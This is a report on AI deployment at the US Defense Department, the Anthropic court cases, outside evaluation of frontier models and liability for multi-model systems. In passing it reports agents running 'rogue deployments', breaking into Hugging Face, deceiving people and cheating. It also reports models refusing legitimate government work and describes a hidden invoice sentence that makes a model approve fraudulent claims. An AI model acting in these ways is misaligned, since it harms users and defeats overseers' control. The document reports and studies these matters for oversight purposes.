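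In December 2025, the department announced GenAI.mil, a platform for unclassified work intended for more than 3 million military members, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini was the first model on the platform. According to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026), officials said at the time that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow.

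#### The 30-day target

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that treats military AI as a race. In the memo (Department of War, 2026), he told the department's AI office to arrange with suppliers to have the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a primary criterion for buying models. Thirty days is less than half the time the insurer's procedure takes for a single use.

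Hegseth also judged that moving too slowly is more dangerous for the department than using models with "imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how reliably a model does what people intend. The memo contains no estimate of either risk.

Other instructions add to the pressure. Project leaders must report every month on how fast they deploy AI, and future funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects missions. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute, which could include the department's own testing rules. Hegseth listed "test and evaluation and certification" in a sentence about eliminating blockers. The sentence ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he saw testing itself as a blocker, though he could have meant removing obstacles that slow testing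 down.

The strategy also requires managers who buy AI to insist on modular systems, so that another company can replace a component without the original contractor's help. This would help any multi-model deployment by making a failed supplier easier to replace. But it also makes it easier to replace a model every month, even if no one has time to validate the new one.

#### The break

The same memo required AI contracts to permit "any lawful use". Anthropic had been negotiating over this since autumn 2025, when the department wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil without usage restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute in detail.

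Anthropic's reasons were partly about validation. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued, based on the company's training and testing of Claude, that the model couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. Anthropic also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it preferred one.

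The department held that the military, not a supplier, decides how to use its tools within the law. Michael argued in a four-page memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the company's models could contain hidden biases. Michael also objected that Anthropic had become hostile in the press and that one of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in an operation abroad. Before the ban, Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

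At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but said the department had many other vendors that had never raised them. Competition among developers gave the department the option of turning to those vendors. Anthropic refused on 26 February, and the next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon within hours.

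As in the game, one developer held back and a rival won the business, but here the dispute was about permitted uses, not how well anyone had tested. In a message to staff, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater", but he was writing as a competitor whose company had lost a customer that day.

A presidential order, not competition, forced some civilian agencies to act at once. The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would disable Claude, and on 2 March told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". These steps were in the wrong order, because a safe replacement starts with a list of what depends on the old model.

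#### Replacing Claude

The military had more time. On 5 March, its chief information officer told the department to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days, by 1 September. On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. The remaining work was therefore late, unless the department had extended the deadline.

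Work on Maven, Palantir's data analysis system for the military, had moved months earlier. Michael said its users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. These reports don't show whether the new models make more mistakes, and users may not notice errors in an intelligence summary that reads well.

By 10 September, 28 weeks had passed since the break. The department hasn't said how many uses there were, so it's unclear whether that was enough time.

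#### The court rulings

Anthropic sued under two laws in two courts and got opposite results. A preliminary ruling in California paused the president's order in March. On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. It also found that designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk violated the procurement law Hegseth had used. The court accepted that the department may choose any supplier it likes.

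The government had conceded in that case that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. If so, replacing Claude did not remove the technical risks described in Michael's memo. Any developer could train a hidden bias into the next version of its model, so the replacements needed the same checks as Claude.

The federal appeals court in Washington reached a different result on 25 September, voting 2-1 to uphold a second designation, made under a 2018 supply-chain law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

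Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes more of the court's reasoning. The 2018 law covers the risk that any person might manipulate a product so that it stops working, and the majority held that the person's motives don't matter. Anthropic replied that it has no remote switch in models it has already delivered. The judges answered that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the department can't rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". The dissenting judge thought the law covers only subversive and deceptive acts, and that an openly stated contract term is neither. In her view, the majority's approach would let the department threaten the next supplier with the same label.

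The majority also accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" and avoid the delay and expense of examining every use of Claude by every main contractor. That may be a good reason for a ban, but a department that skips this inquiry still has to do most of it when it installs another model, because somebody has to list the uses before testing the new model on them.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation under the 2018 law stands until a court decides otherwise.

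#### ChatGPT's late arrival on GenAI.mil

While the military was removing Claude from classified systems, it was adding models to its unclassified platform, GenAI.mil, more slowly than planned. OpenAI announced the project on 9 February in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). In June, the company expected to launch in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). ChatGPT arrived on 31 August, about eight weeks later than expected and 203 days after the announcement. Grok was added at the same time.

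Tucker (2026) reports in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that the launch followed months of security testing. This counts against the simplest version of the racing argument, because the department had a strong incentive to hurry and a supplier that was ready to start in July, but still waited. Testing may not have caused the delay, though, since contracts and technical work can also take longer than expected. The 203 days also don't prove that the department missed its 30-day target, which runs from a model's public release, not a product's announcement.

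The department also limited the first version to chat, files, projects and custom assistants, mainly for paperwork in planning, policy, logistics and administration, and left other features for later. In September, an official complained to Vincent that GenAI.mil had no programming interface, couldn't be used to build agents and had no access to email. Those gaps frustrate users, but they also limit the damage a badly validated model could do.

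Demand was high even before ChatGPT arrived. GenAI.mil had almost 1.7 million users in early July (Kelley, 2026). Some of this demand comes from managers. Another official told Vincent that staff may not bring a product to the official's office unless they have run it through AI at least once. The official reasonably wanted them to learn a new skill, but a rule like this also leads staff to use AI on tasks where nobody has checked that the model helps.

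#### What is public about validation

| Models | What is public | What is not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, before the ban | Cloud hosts and the department tested each new version before approving it | The results, and the standard for passing |
| Replacements on classified systems | About 90% of the work had moved by 10 September; Michael says users are pleased | Which tests the department repeated, the error rates, and whether it adapted its controls |
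| ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil | Both have security clearance for sensitive unclassified information; ChatGPT had months of security testing | How accurate they are on the department's own documents |

The entry for Claude comes from undisputed facts in the California case. Evaluators gave each new version prompts that imitated real work and compared its answers with earlier results and with human answers. Anthropic neither ran nor supervised these tests. The department therefore knew how to validate a model independently of its developer. It may well have used the same process for the replacements, but it hasn't said so publicly, and some of the details would probably be classified.

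Security clearance is separate from validation. In *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform*, Oliverio (2026) describes the relevant clearance, Impact Level 5, as a cloud-security standard. Because it concerns how safely a system stores and handles sensitive data, a model could meet the standard and still misstate a regulation in every third answer.

A model can be approved for government use and still be poorly suited to an agency's work. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude instead of the one adapted for government, and the model refused some of the agency's prompts. Testing it on the agency's own questions would have revealed these refusals before launch. Anthropic and its partners then adjusted the model for the agency's work.

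The public record shows strong pressure to move fast, at least one launch the department didn't rush, and a large replacement whose quality outsiders can't judge. It doesn't show that the department skipped a necessary test. The department could resolve much of this uncertainty without revealing secrets by publishing how many uses it moved to the new models, what share of them it retested, and how often the new models failed where Claude had succeeded.

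### What holds companies back

Several forces raise the expected penalty for rushing or reduce the gain from it. A buyer's entry test is probably the strongest, because it applies to every supplier. If nobody can sell to GenAI.mil without passing the security tests, a developer gains nothing by skipping them, and its rivals don't have to trust its promise to run them. But buyers can also reward rushing. A supplier that takes 60 days to prepare a model for military use is at a disadvantage under Hegseth's 30-day criterion, however good its reasons.

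Reputation affects developers unevenly. User complaints led OpenAI to withdraw its flattering update within days, while xAI won its military contract despite Grok's antisemitic comments. After its refusal in February, Anthropic told the court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Yet in May, Ramp's figures showed more businesses paying Anthropic than OpenAI. Some customers may have admired the refusal, but Anthropic was already growing quickly, so the figures show only that a developer can lose its largest government customer and keep gaining others.

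Liability works like the penalty in the game, as long as someone can trace the harm to the firm that rushed. This is hard when several companies supplied parts of the system. A deployer also suffers some of the harm from its own mistakes, which gives it a reason to validate even if those mistakes never reach a court.

Delay also has drawbacks. One of the officials who spoke to Vincent pays for Claude privately and claims to finish in 20 minutes at home what takes four hours on government systems. That is one person's impression, but even a much smaller difference would add up across 1.7 million users. A deployer that puts off an upgrade may also keep a less honest model. In peralice's small experiment, Claude Fable 5.1 cheated more often than its successor.

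The insurer can estimate when waiting is worthwhile. In this example, with invented numbers, B wrongly decides 1% of the 1,000 claims it handles each week, the new model is expected to get 0.5% wrong, and each wrong decision costs the insurer $2,000. Switching would save $10,000 a week, so a nine-week validation costs $90,000 in avoidable errors, plus about $39,000 for staff at $60 an hour. If the new model instead got 3% wrong and nobody noticed for nine weeks, its errors would cost $360,000 more than B's.

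If p is the chance that the new model is the bad one, rushing is cheaper for the insurer when

360,000p < 90,000(1 − p) + 39,000

which is true when p is below about 29%. An insurer that has tested a small update on past claims might reasonably put the risk lower than that and go ahead. If the errors would take 26 weeks to notice instead of nine, the threshold falls to about 11%. Good monitoring therefore makes it safer to move quickly.

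The estimate is too favourable to rushing if policyholders bear most of the harm, as they do when the insurer wrongly refuses a claim and they don't complain. It also leaves out rare disasters, such as a flaw that lets one fraudster collect on hundreds of false claims. Until the validation is finished, the insurer can restrict the new model to the same low-risk work that D could do during an outage, rather than use it for everything or leave it idle for nine weeks.

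## Outside evaluators who examine several companies

The insurer can test its four models on its own claims, but it can't see how the developers tested them or what went wrong inside those companies before release. Each developer knows this only for its own models. An outside evaluator that examines several companies can ask them all the same questions and read evidence that none of them publishes. It can also notice faults that recur across companies. If a model in training deletes an error log, its developer may blame an odd training task. An evaluator who has learned of the same behavior at two other companies would look for a common cause.

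Detecting some faults also takes unusual skills. Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, argues that these skills differ from those a company needs to build a model. An outside group can gather such specialists and have them work with several companies, but only if outside assessment becomes normal practice. The Frontier Model Forum stresses that internal teams know their own systems deeply, so outsiders can complement their work but not replace it.

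Companies' promises to evaluators are mostly about access, meaning what the evaluator may examine. It matters just as much that the evaluator is independent, that it is free to publish what it finds, and that somebody acts on its findings. An evaluator is independent if the company can't sway its judgement through money, ownership or the choice of who does the work.

An evaluator can have deep access, freedom to publish or independence without having the others. A consultant may have full access but publish none of the findings. A university researcher with an ordinary account can publish freely but sees little. Stanford HAI, Stanford University's AI institute, notes that companies can restrict such accounts and often block the requests that would expose a flaw. *FLARE-AI* (2026) places evaluations on a scale of independence, from a company's own staff through contractors to outsiders. Evaluators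 with deep access are rarely at the independent end because they need the company's permission.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide access into three parts: access to the model itself, information about it, and time to study it. They find that evaluators often get too little of all three. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means.

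### METR's report on four companies

The broadest attempt so far to examine several developers from the inside is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May. It covers the risks from AI agents that developers use in their own work. METR proceeded as follows:

1. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' full reasoning text.
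2. Each company supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how its staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the technology was progressing.
3. METR combined this with its own tests and public sources, and sorted the evidence into what agents could do, whether they might try to do harm, and whether the safeguards would stop them.
4. METR wrote a private report for each company.
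5. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
6. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication, as a notice and not a request for approval.

METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't have made it very hard to shut down.

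METR examined companies rather than individual models, and intends to do so again. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) argues that periodically reviewing a company is much more promising for this kind of risk than assessing one model at its release. Company reviews also suit the pace of releases. When Google launches four models in seven weeks, a review of any one of them is soon out of date, but the company's monitoring practices probably change more slowly.

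The companies had no right to approve the final report, which METR calls a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But they could leave silently at any point before they approved the use of their information. Suppose ten companies join such a review, three have a serious problem, and two of those three leave. The public report would then describe a problem at one of eight companies, or 13%, when the true rate is 30%. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) accepts that exit clauses encourage companies to take part, but objects that the clauses let a developer keep adverse findings from the public. Requiring the evaluator to announce every departure would deter some companies from joining, but readers would know to ask why a company had left.

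METR discloses its other compromises. It mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, with which it needs good relations to be let in again. METR stands by its conclusions, and nothing in the published account suggests that they are wrong. But a buyer would want to compare the companies, and METR was better placed than almost anyone to make that comparison.

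### The case for working inside the company

Outside evaluators used to do much of their testing on a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (29 September 2026) gives three reasons why this isn't enough. Some of the worst dangers may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before customers get it. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use, as much as on the model. And models can increasingly detect when they are being tested.

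An embedded evaluator works inside the developer with almost the same access as an employee, and could study earlier versions of a model, its training records and its behaviour in ordinary internal work. Apollo Research gives the example of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face. The cause arose much earlier in development, so testing the final model could not have caught it.

Apollo Research wants to do this work and also offers a monitoring product, so it would benefit if companies accepted the argument. The point about procedures is still hard to dispute. If B's developer tests one set of safeguards and ships another, the insurer can't learn from testing the finished model how that happened or whether it will happen again.

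In September 2026 the leading developers accepted the idea in principle. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Ten days later, the company published its priorities for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants them to examine its safety cases, which are structured arguments that it manages an activity's risks adequately. Assessors would check whether the evidence holds up and whether staff followed the conditions. Developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions.

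Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations tried to prevent this with an open letter on 18 September, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Its signatories include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and staff of evaluators that hoped to be embedded. The letter sets five minimum conditions, which are a useful standard for judging what OpenAI agreed to two months later.

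### What OpenAI agreed in November

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as evaluators. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models try to subvert their developer's control and whether anyone would detect it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Goodfire will analyse models' internal activity during training. Transluce will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

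The most detailed public account of the terms is Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Condition in the letter | Terms that Transluce describes |
|---|---|
| Independent evaluators with full editorial control and no reward that depends on their findings | Transluce takes no payment and controls its report; OpenAI pays for computing and must approve the staff |
| Several evaluators with different expertise | OpenAI chose four, with different subjects |
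| Publication of findings and evidence, with time-limited redactions for a few specified reasons, and direct contact with the board | OpenAI can request redactions of any non-public information; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models; a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the full findings |
| Protection from retaliation, and funding that survives unwelcome findings | None listed |
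| Access like that of highly privileged employees | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts; OpenAI decides on requests for more |

Transluce itself says that this is not comparable to "employee-level" access. The ban on publishing results about internal models does less harm to the insurer than to the public, since the insurer uses only released models. But it also removes one of the main reasons for embedding, which was to learn about dangers that arise before release.

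Apollo Research also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently, according to its terms, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain its own limits essential. The right improves on a silent exit because readers learn that something is missing, even if they don't learn what.

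Critics say the pilots fall well short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. Von Arx values interviews because employees "tell you what you're missing". OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo Research also considers the terms too narrow for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training".

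Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because nobody forced OpenAI to accept them, but finds that they don't meet the pledge. This is fair, since two of the four evaluators say much the same. The pilots may still uncover something important, because even a narrow look at the largest training run is more access than any outsider had before. Transluce's six weeks began only in early December.

The pilots also can't be used to compare developers, because all four evaluators cover a single company, whereas METR covered four companies in its report. A buyer choosing between OpenAI and Anthropic would learn more if Transluce asked both the same questions. Anthropic has promised embedded evaluators too, but Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether the company's approach will create meaningful oversight.

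### Who chooses the evaluators, and who pays

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), claims about AI safety still rest entirely on companies' own tests or on evaluators that companies selected. A company that selects its own evaluator can choose a lenient one. An evaluator that works for several companies depends less on any one of them, but it still has a reason to be lenient, because all of them would prefer a mild report.

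Evaluators can similarly depend on developers for money, even if they charge no fees. METR has donors, but developers also give it access and free use of their models, which it uses for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Losing these would hurt METR because its work consists of testing the newest models. The Federation of American Scientists proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. Evaluators would then not risk their next contract by writing a harsh report, provided that the body also had a say in who gets access. If companies could still turn evaluators away, lenient evaluators would keep their advantage.

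Goodfire's role shows how hard it can be to classify an evaluator. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. That may be the quickest way to get a fault fixed, but the public shouldn't count it as an independent check.

Some critics suspect evaluators of the opposite bias, looking too hard for disasters. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Using several evaluators with different backgrounds, as the letter recommends, is a sensible response to either suspicion.

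The choice of what to assess may matter more to ordinary users than bias does. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than people. None of the four pilots tests whether a model wrongly refuses valid insurance claims. A developer could truthfully advertise that outside experts had examined its models, and a careless buyer might take that as evidence that the models handle claims correctly.

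### Secrecy and safety on the evaluator's side

Evaluators and developers can both have reasons for secrecy besides hiding bad news. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators have secrets, such as their private test questions. Developers have methods that an evaluator could leak to a rival. An evaluator can sometimes work around this secrecy by examining confidential material and publishing only its conclusion. Readers then have to trust the evaluator, so its independence matters more when it can show them less.

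A better arrangement would give each party the information it needs. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that the assessed company and an oversight body receive the full report. If an evaluation uses information from both a developer and a deployer, each would receive the findings relevant to its own system but not the other's secrets. The insurer could then learn how B performs in its claims system without learning how B's developer trained it. The public would get a statement of what the evaluator examined, the overall result and its limitations.

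Evaluators can also cause harm, as AISI did when agents in its cybersecurity test acted against real people. They often test unreleased models, or models with some safeguards switched off, so they need a closed test environment, live monitoring and a duty to report their own accidents. An evaluator that works with four companies holds confidential information about all four, which makes it an attractive target for thieves.

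### Whether companies act on the findings

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to ensure that the results of outside evaluations are useful. An evaluator can spend months inside a company and still be unable to confirm the claim that matters.

Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes how OpenAI changed GPT-5.5's safeguards before release and said that its own testing campaigns had confirmed the fix. AISI had access to the model but couldn't properly test the final configuration, so its evidence was about a version that customers never used. The fix may have worked, but the public had to rely on OpenAI's claim that it did.

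Even good evidence changes nothing if the company ignores it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, is the most systematic study of whether companies respond. Casper, Singh and colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They extracted 1,120 findings and then narrowed them down:

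| Step | Findings |
|---|---|
| All findings about leading models | 1,120 |
| Adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that may pose a credible safety hazard | 211 |
| Those that met set criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Those with no specific and proportionate public response from the company | 154 |

The last row accounts for 86% of the 179. A company counted as responding only if it publicly documented a specific measure, such as a change to the model or a new safeguard, and explicitly linked it to the finding. Governments did little more. Casper, Singh and colleagues found that 40 of the 211 adverse findings had some use in policy, but only one case involved binding action.

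The 86% would include any flaw that a developer fixed quietly or without crediting the evaluator, so it may overstate the share of findings that companies ignored. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154, the share without any fix would be 43%. Nobody outside the companies knows the real number, so a deployer that reads about a flaw in B can't tell whether it still exists. Casper signed the open letter, so he had a view on the subject beforehand, but the counting rules are clear enough for a sceptic to apply them again.

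Evaluators' findings sometimes lead companies to make changes. After reviewing part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public version along the lines described in an updated review, and promised a further review if other changes affected its opinion. This changed only the document, not the model, but it included a second review after the company replied, which most evaluations lack. Casper, Singh and colleagues recommend formal procedures for response, repair and follow-up, modelled on the oversight of industries such as food, drugs and transport. The insurer can do a little of this itself by asking each supplier, before it buys, for a written answer to every published adverse finding about the model.

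### Passing a flaw on to other developers

A response from one developer may not be enough, because other developers' models can share the flaw. Suppose a fraudster discovers a sentence that makes B approve the claim when it appears in tiny print on an invoice. If the trick has an independent 40% chance of working on each of the insurer's other three models, there is a 78% chance that it works on at least one of them. Models' failures tend to overlap, which makes the trick less likely to work on at least one of the three but more likely to work on all of them.

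In March 2025, Longpre and colleagues proposed a system for such cases in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They called for standard flaw reports, legal protection for researchers who report in good faith, and shared infrastructure to carry reports to everyone affected. Software security has had similar arrangements for decades. A report on the invoice trick could travel like this:

1. The insurer's staff record the invoice text, B's exact configuration and how often the trick works, and remove the policyholder's details.
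2. They send a standard form to B's developer and to a coordinator that serves all developers.
3. The coordinator tries the trick on other models and alerts the developers and hosts of those that fail.
4. The developers get a fixed time to respond, perhaps 60 days, and the coordinator tests their fixes.
5. The coordinator warns deployers and publishes a description, leaving out the exact sentence if it still works anywhere.

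Downloaded models are the hardest to handle because the warning has to reach every deployer that runs its own copy. Wider sharing also makes leaks more likely, and a fraudster who learns of the trick on the first day has 60 days to use it. An early warning is probably worth that risk if customers can block the flaw themselves, for example with a filter for tiny print. If only developers can fix it, the coordinator should tell fewer people at first.

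Parts of such a system already exist. METR has assembled a collection of incidents in which agents deceived people or exceeded their instructions, drawn from developers' published safety reports, private reports by companies and its own tests. The collection helps researchers see patterns across developers, but it depends partly on what companies choose to share and isn't designed to deliver urgent warnings. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* proposes that evaluators share information about recurring failures in anonymous, combined form, which would make companies less afraid that rivals will use their reports as advertising.

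No service seems to routinely report a flaw found in one developer's model to all the others. For now, the insurer would have to try the invoice trick on A, C and D itself and write to each developer separately, without knowing whether any of them has a duty to reply.

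## Who is responsible when several companies supply the models

Laws and contracts determine whether a developer must answer an insurer's letter or pay for harm its model caused. They mostly deal with one company at a time, and are hardest to apply when several companies each contribute a small part of the same mistake.

### Eighteen refused claims

In a hypothetical case, D's developer updates the model on a Sunday night without telling customers. On Monday B stops responding, and for two days D decides all the insurer's claims, 400 in total. The updated D classifies burst pipes as floods, which the policy excludes. It refuses 60 claims, 30 of them wrongly. C catches 12 of the mistakes. The other 18 policyholders receive letters refusing valid claims worth an average of $4,000 each, for a total of $72,000.

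To keep the roles separate, assume also that a cloud company hosts D and that a software firm, the integrator, connected the four models and sold the finished system to the insurer.

| Company | What it contributed | What it could have done | Who could make it pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| D's developer | Changed how D reads "flood" | Announced the update and kept the old version available | Its direct customers, within their contract |
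| Host | Served the new version under the old name | Labelled the version | Its direct customers, within their contract |
| Integrator | Sent claims to D without checking its version | Held claims when D's version changed; tested C on D's mistakes | The insurer, within their contract |
| Insurer | Adopted the refusals and sent the letters | Had adjusters read D's refusals | Policyholders and the insurance regulator |

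Asking who caused the harm doesn't narrow the list much. If any one of the update, the outage or C's oversight hadn't happened, nobody would have received a wrong letter.

Asking who could have prevented it is more useful, because precautions differ in cost. American courts sometimes use a test from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose. A company is careless if it skips a precaution and

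cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the harm

Reading D's 60 refusals would have taken adjusters 15 hours, or $900 at $60 an hour. That was worth doing if the chance of a failure like this one was above $900 / $72,000, or 1.25%, which is a low threshold for a model that had hardly been used. An email from D's developer would have cost less, but it would have helped only if somebody had then retested D.

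Legal liability is clearest for the insurer. It owes policyholders the money due under their policies, whichever model made the mistake. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

There is also a practical reason to hold the insurer liable first. The insurer is best placed to catch the mistakes, but it profits from missing them, because it keeps $72,000 that it owes if none of the 18 policyholders complains.

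Policyholders would find it harder to sue the suppliers. The EU's new product liability rules treat software as a product and cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. But they compensate people for injury, damaged property and lost personal data, not for an unpaid insurance claim. Suppliers can still sometimes be sued on other grounds. In July 2024 a federal court in California let a job applicant's discrimination suit proceed against Workday, which sells screening software, on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent.

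### What the EU's AI Act adds

The AI Act distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider develops a model or system and supplies it or puts it to use under its own name. The developer of model D is the provider of a general-purpose model, the integrator is the provider of the claims system, and the insurer is the system's deployer. If the insurer connected the four models itself, it would be both the provider and the deployer of the system.

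Since 2 August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to keep their documentation up to date and give companies that build on a model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. Providers of the most powerful models must also test for risks to society as a whole, reduce them, and report serious incidents. D's developer should have revised its documentation after the Sunday update, but the Act doesn't set a notice period for updates. The duty to test doesn't cover misreading "flood", which is not a risk to society as a whole. The developer of a free, openly published model such as A may not owe the insurer this documentation unless the model is among the most powerful.

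The EU has just postponed the strictest duties, which apply to high-risk systems. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, it moved the starting date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. AI built into regulated products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028. Two new prohibitions already took effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Since the same day, providers of older systems that generate text, images or sound have had to meet the Act's transparency rules for such output.

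The insurer's system probably isn't high-risk even after 2027. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not home insurance or claims handling. The European Commission's guidelines on classifying systems are in draft, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus*, so the official reading of the list isn't final.

If the insurer used the same models to price life insurance, it would face far more duties from December 2027. The integrator would have to manage the system's risks, make it record events automatically, design it so that people can oversee it, and monitor it after the sale. The insurer would have to follow the integrator's instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and report serious incidents. The integrator would also need a written agreement with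 its suppliers about the information and technical access it requires from them, which is the closest the Act comes to a rule for systems that combine several companies' models.

A deployer takes on the provider's duties if it does one of three things:

- puts its own name on a high-risk system
- substantially modifies a high-risk system
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk

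Replacing D in the life insurance system could count as a substantial modification. If the integrator planned for the replacement and assessed it beforehand, the insurer remains a deployer. Otherwise, the insurer may become a provider by changing one line in a settings file. An emergency switch to an unassessed model raises the same problem and leaves no time for legal advice. Fine-tuning A on old claims is less likely to make the insurer the provider of that model. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that fine-tunes a model generally becomes its provider only if the further training uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training.

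Data protection law fills part of the gap for home insurance. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, companies generally may not let a machine alone make decisions that seriously affect a person. When this is allowed, for example because a contract requires it, the person can usually demand that a human, not model C, review the decision. In 2023 the EU's highest court also held that a credit-scoring company itself makes such a decision if lenders rely heavily on its score. An integrator whose system proposes refusals that the insurer always accepts could be in a similar position.

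### SB 53 and what it leaves to deployers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new or substantially changed model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The law also protects employees who warn of catastrophic risks.

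*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, explains the reasoning behind California's SB 53. Legislators may lock in bad policies if they act early or leave people exposed if they wait, and SB 53 is meant to produce evidence in the meantime. The state trusts companies to design their own precautions, because they have most of the expertise, but gives public bodies the means to check what the companies report. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues think California still needs better evaluators and more complete incident reports. Some of the report's contributors have since joined Anthropic, which the law covers, or the state office that receives the incident reports.

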